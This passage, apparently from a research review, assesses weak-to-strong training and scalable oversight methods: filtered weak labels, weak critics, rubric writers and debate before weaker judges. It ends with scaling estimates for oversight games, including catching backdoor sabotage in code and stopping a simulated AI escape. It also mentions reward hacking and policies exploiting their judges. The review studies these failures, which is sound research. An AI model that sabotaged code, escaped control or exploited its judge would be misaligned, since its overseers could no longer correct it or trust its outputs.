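| Maths, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

The filter matters most in the last row, where random weak labels left the student less accurate than its teacher and than it had been before training. The trusted labels made it nearly as accurate as correct labels did. On general knowledge and competition maths, random labels already worked well, and the filter added only about a point.

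With Qwen models, students trained on the trusted labels did better at chess than students trained on correct ones, mainly because the filter chose better examples. When the researchers kept the chosen puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The filter favours easier puzzles, but this explains the gain only for the smaller students.

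The gains also build up over several steps. The researchers used each trained student as the teacher for a larger one, and the 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% without the filter.

The method needs many correct labels, although it is meant to work without them. The general-knowledge filter was trained on about 100,000 labelled questions and the chess filter on up to 50,000 labelled puzzles. The chess teachers needed another 10,000 labelled puzzles to produce legal moves reliably. Fewer labels can still help. In one chess test, where guessing would give 50%, the filter scored a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time after training on 50,000 puzzles, 84% after 1,000 and 76% after 100.

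The labelled questions also have to resemble the new ones. A filter trained on chess did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, at 56%. The general-knowledge filter did much better on new datasets, scoring above 99% on ARC and OpenBookQA, 85% on SciQ and 76% on SocialIQA. The ARC and OpenBookQA scores may be inflated, however. The filter was trained on the MMLU benchmark, and the large training file that accompanies MMLU includes questions from both datasets, so the filter had probably seen many of them with their answers.

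Finally, the experiments used correct answers to the new questions to choose how many of the teacher's labels to keep, though not which ones. A developer could choose that number with a small labelled sample instead. In a test that aimed for an error rate below 10%, this approach kept 16% of the labels.

### What a PGR near 1 establishes

A student can have a high PGR without learning much from its teacher. On the general-knowledge questions, the untrained 14-billion-parameter student already has a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78. Training on random weak labels raises that to 0.97, the same figure Anthropic's agents reached. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the untrained student's score, instead of the teacher's, as the baseline for measuring recovery.

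The agents' score of 0.97 is more informative because most of the methods they started from scored around 0.2 on the same task. It is good evidence that, for this pair of models and this kind of data, weak labels combined with the student's existing knowledge can work nearly as well as correct labels.

The ceiling depends on how the researchers train the comparison model, so a student with a PGR near 1 may still have room to improve. A better choice of examples put one chess student above its ceiling. Averaging 16 models, as the agents' method that scored 0.93 does, would probably also help a model trained on correct labels, so PGR overstates the benefit of such a method unless the ceiling model is averaged too. A student with a high PGR may also be unsafe as a reward model to train a policy against.

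The agents also needed correct labels to find their method, even though the student never trained on those labels, because every PGR the agents received came from a server that held the answers. A developer with no correct labels can't run that search, and would have to use a method that worked elsewhere and trust that it will work again.

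## Weak models as critics and rubric writers for stronger ones

In the weak-to-strong experiments so far, the weak model supplied labels. It can also give advice that the strong model may or may not follow. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model suggest how a stronger one should revise its answer, without solving the problem or giving a verdict. A critique could be as general as noting a missing condition or a boundary case to check.

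In the first experiment, which involved no training, the strong model answered, the weak model wrote a critique, and the strong model revised its answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one try and the percentage solved at least once in 16 tries.

| Test | Critic and strong model | One try, alone | One try, with critic | 16 tries, alone | 16 tries, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
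| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-mini 3.8B, Phi-4 14B | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4-mini 3.8B, Phi-4 14B | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| AIME (competition maths) | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The 16-try scores overstate the critic's benefit on GPQA, where each question has four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time, so anything that makes the model change its answer more often raises this score. Only the IFEval gain is large; in one try, the gain was about three questions out of 198 on GPQA and two out of 60 on AIME.

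Even there, the critic may contribute little to the improvement. Jin and colleagues tested this by reusing critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. The strong model still reached 88.0% on IFEval in 16 tries, compared with 77.8% alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a second attempt. Jin and colleagues didn't have the strong model revise its answer without a critique, or criticise itself, so we can't tell how much the weak model added.

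On GPQA, bad critiques did real harm. With four tries, they lowered the score to 68.2%, compared with 74.7% for the strong model alone.

### Training on the critiques

To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues train the strong model to answer as if it had already read the critique:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using its critique. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a rubric-based check finds the critique relevant and useful.
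3. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the question and the critique. It then goes through the original answer and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point.
4. The strong model, which doesn't see the critique, trains to match those probabilities.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If $S$ is the set of kept examples, each with a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a critique $f$, the training minimises

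$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y,f)\in S}\ \sum_{t}\ \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \big\|\ \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\bar{\pi}$ is the frozen copy, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a question sets a limit of 100 words and the critique warns that the answer is too long. After 90 words, the copy that has read the warning might put 60% on ending the answer, while the model in training puts 10%. Training raises the 10%.

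On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. The science experiment used smaller Qwen models, with 129 questions for training and 121 for testing. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but had fallen to 39.3% after ten, leaving a gain of about one point.

Jin and colleagues argue that criticising is easier for a weak model than labelling, but they compare their method with OpenAI's without experimental results for the same models trained on weak labels. The filter also needs the correct answers, although they present the method as suited to tasks where reliable labels are unavailable. A developer who has the answers could train the strong model on them directly, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

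Without the filter, the strong model would also learn from misleading critiques, and a weak model's help can easily be misleading. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a four-billion-parameter one took turns writing out the reasoning for a problem, and the larger model always gave the final answer.

| Helper for the 4B model | Maths | Logical reasoning |
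|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained 1.7B model | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| 1.7B model trained to solve the problems itself | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| 1.7B model trained to help a partner | 96.1% | 82.8% |

Training the small model to solve problems made it better at maths on its own but worse at helping with maths. The version trained to help did no clear harm, and its gain in reasoning was two questions out of 128. Training it to help also required an answer key, because the helper was rewarded when its partner's final answer was correct.

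### When checking needs the same knowledge as solving

The argument for using weak models as critics and rubric writers is that finding a fault in an answer, or stating what the answer must do, is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one for repeated digits.

Language models are somewhat better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave models hard programming problems and visual puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of them but correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. A judge that approved every answer would have been right only about as often as the models solved the problems, so the higher accuracy reflects real checking ability.

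The advantage depends on the task. With the same critic and strong model, the one-try gain in Jin and colleagues' experiment was 10.5 points on IFEval and 1.5 on GPQA. IFEval tests instructions such as word limits and required phrases, which a critic can check by reading the response. A critic usually has to know organic chemistry to find the mistake in a GPQA answer about it. Krumdick and colleagues' judges also had trouble finding mistakes in answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

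A single task can require both kinds of checking. Suppose a delivery company asks a strong model for a method that always finds the cheapest route between two depots, with a proof that it works. The proof must fit on two pages and cite any theorem it uses. Drivers get a rebate on some roads, so those roads have a negative cost, but no round trip makes a profit.

The model's solution uses Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, and adapts the textbook proof. But that proof assumes that extending a route never makes it cheaper, which is false when there are rebates. Say the road from A to B costs 3, the road from A to C costs 4, and the road from C to B pays back 2. The algorithm fixes the cost of reaching B at 3 before it checks the roads out of C, but going through C costs only 4 − 2 = 2.

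A weaker model has to write the rubric for this task.

| Possible criterion | What the writer needs to know | Does the flawed proof pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Fits on two pages | The request | Yes |
| Cites every theorem it uses | The request | Yes |
| Explains how the method handles rebates | The request | Perhaps, if it includes a confident sentence about them |
| Gives the cheapest route on 100 small road networks with rebates | That a program can check small cases by listing every route | Almost certainly not |
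| Does not assume that extending a route never makes it cheaper | Where the textbook proof breaks down | No |

The weak model can write the first four criteria but probably not the last. As the fourth shows, a model can sometimes catch a mistake it couldn't find itself by asking for evidence that would expose it. This works only if the judge can run code and the problem has small cases to test. A long proof in abstract algebra may have no such cases. Even when they exist, a method can pass every small test and still fail on a large network.

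A weak model is more useful as a critic than as a rubric writer here. A question in its critique about whether the proof still works with rebates may be enough for the strong model to use what it has learned about the limits of Dijkstra's algorithm and fix the mistake. A rubric relies on a judge to check the proof against the criterion, and a judge that misses the problem will accept a confident sentence as meeting it.

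### Has a weak writer trained a stronger policy?

No available experiment isolates the effect of a clearly weaker rubric writer on a stronger policy. Gunjal and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter writer was about as capable as its policy, Mei and colleagues' policy wrote its own rubrics, and the small writer in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* had learned from another model's outputs.

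The closest experiment is in *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy to answer questions by searching for facts and combining them. At each step, a second Qwen model wrote three criteria for the policy's latest action and scored the action against them. The researchers varied the second model's size and tested each resulting policy on 500 questions.

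| Size of the rubric model | Policy's exact answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 42.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.4% |
| 4 billion | 42.8% |
| 8 billion | 42.0% |

A rubric writer about a seventh of the policy's size did as well as one twice the policy's size. But all four writers had first been trained to imitate rubrics by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and a penalty during later training kept their wording close to what they had learned. The training also pushed each writer's scores for a series of steps to add up to 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The small writer could therefore rely on a stronger model's criteria and the answer key. The choice of writer could also make little difference, because scoring the steps without a written rubric still gave 39.8%.

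By contrast, using a weaker rubric writer hurt performance in *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans. The policy's two overall scores fell by 2.0 and 1.2 points, about twice as much as when a weaker model was used to extract material from papers. But the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, so even the weaker writer was probably stronger than the policy.

A proper test would change only the rubric writer, as Gunjal and colleagues did, but would include a writer much weaker than the policy. That writer would have no reference answers and no training on a stronger model's rubrics. On a task like the route proof, a policy trained on the weak writer's rubrics would probably improve the proof's length and citations, but perhaps not its logic at all.

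### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to follow the argument.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of two-choice questions to test whether weaker models can judge stronger ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of each debate, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with the judge answering alone.

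Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate had less of an advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, most judges did better with a debate than alone, though not as well as when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.

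Debate looked more useful when the strong model chose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the strong model, the judge rejected many more of its wrong answers and a few more of its right ones. This is probably better for training overall, because approving a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it.

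Elasky and colleagues later found a condition that separates cases where debate works from cases where it doesn't. In their version, one copy of a strong model proposes an answer and another decides whether to agree. The last column shows how much better the judge told right answers from wrong ones with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. The gain is measured on a 100-point scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

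| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +7 to +14, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65% | 52% | none |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 68% | 59% | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +16 |

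All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this can't explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also did much less of its own checking. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model had verified the answer in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer with some labelled examples could measure whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge, and whether the judge still checks answers itself, before relying on debate.

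Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost no verdicts, but they may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained with a deliberately weakened judge did better when the debate included a rebuttal, which nearly made up for the weaker judge.

Weak judges may also do better when the strong models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did about 3% worse than debate with stronger judges. The result comes from only one pair of models.

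People may get more from debate than small models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known technologies. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single consultant made no significant difference. Among AI judges not given a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%, roughly chance. Even the human judgments, at 58% accuracy on a two-way choice, would make very noisy training labels.

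### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Most of these experiments use one or two capability gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes with the size of the gap. They had many pairs of models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

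$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between responses.

They used these lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would work only 51% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

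| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so Debate only appears to be the exception. In every game, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

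How fast it falls depends on whether the overseer or the model being overseen gains more from greater ability. In debate, stronger models were better judges, but debaters' ratings barely changed with ability. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than overseers, mainly because stronger attackers' sabotaged programs worked more often. Among backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect.

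The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. They come from straight lines fitted to results from models from 2025 or earlier, and a prompt had told those models to play a part. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments showed that a policy in training can exploit its judge without such an instruction.
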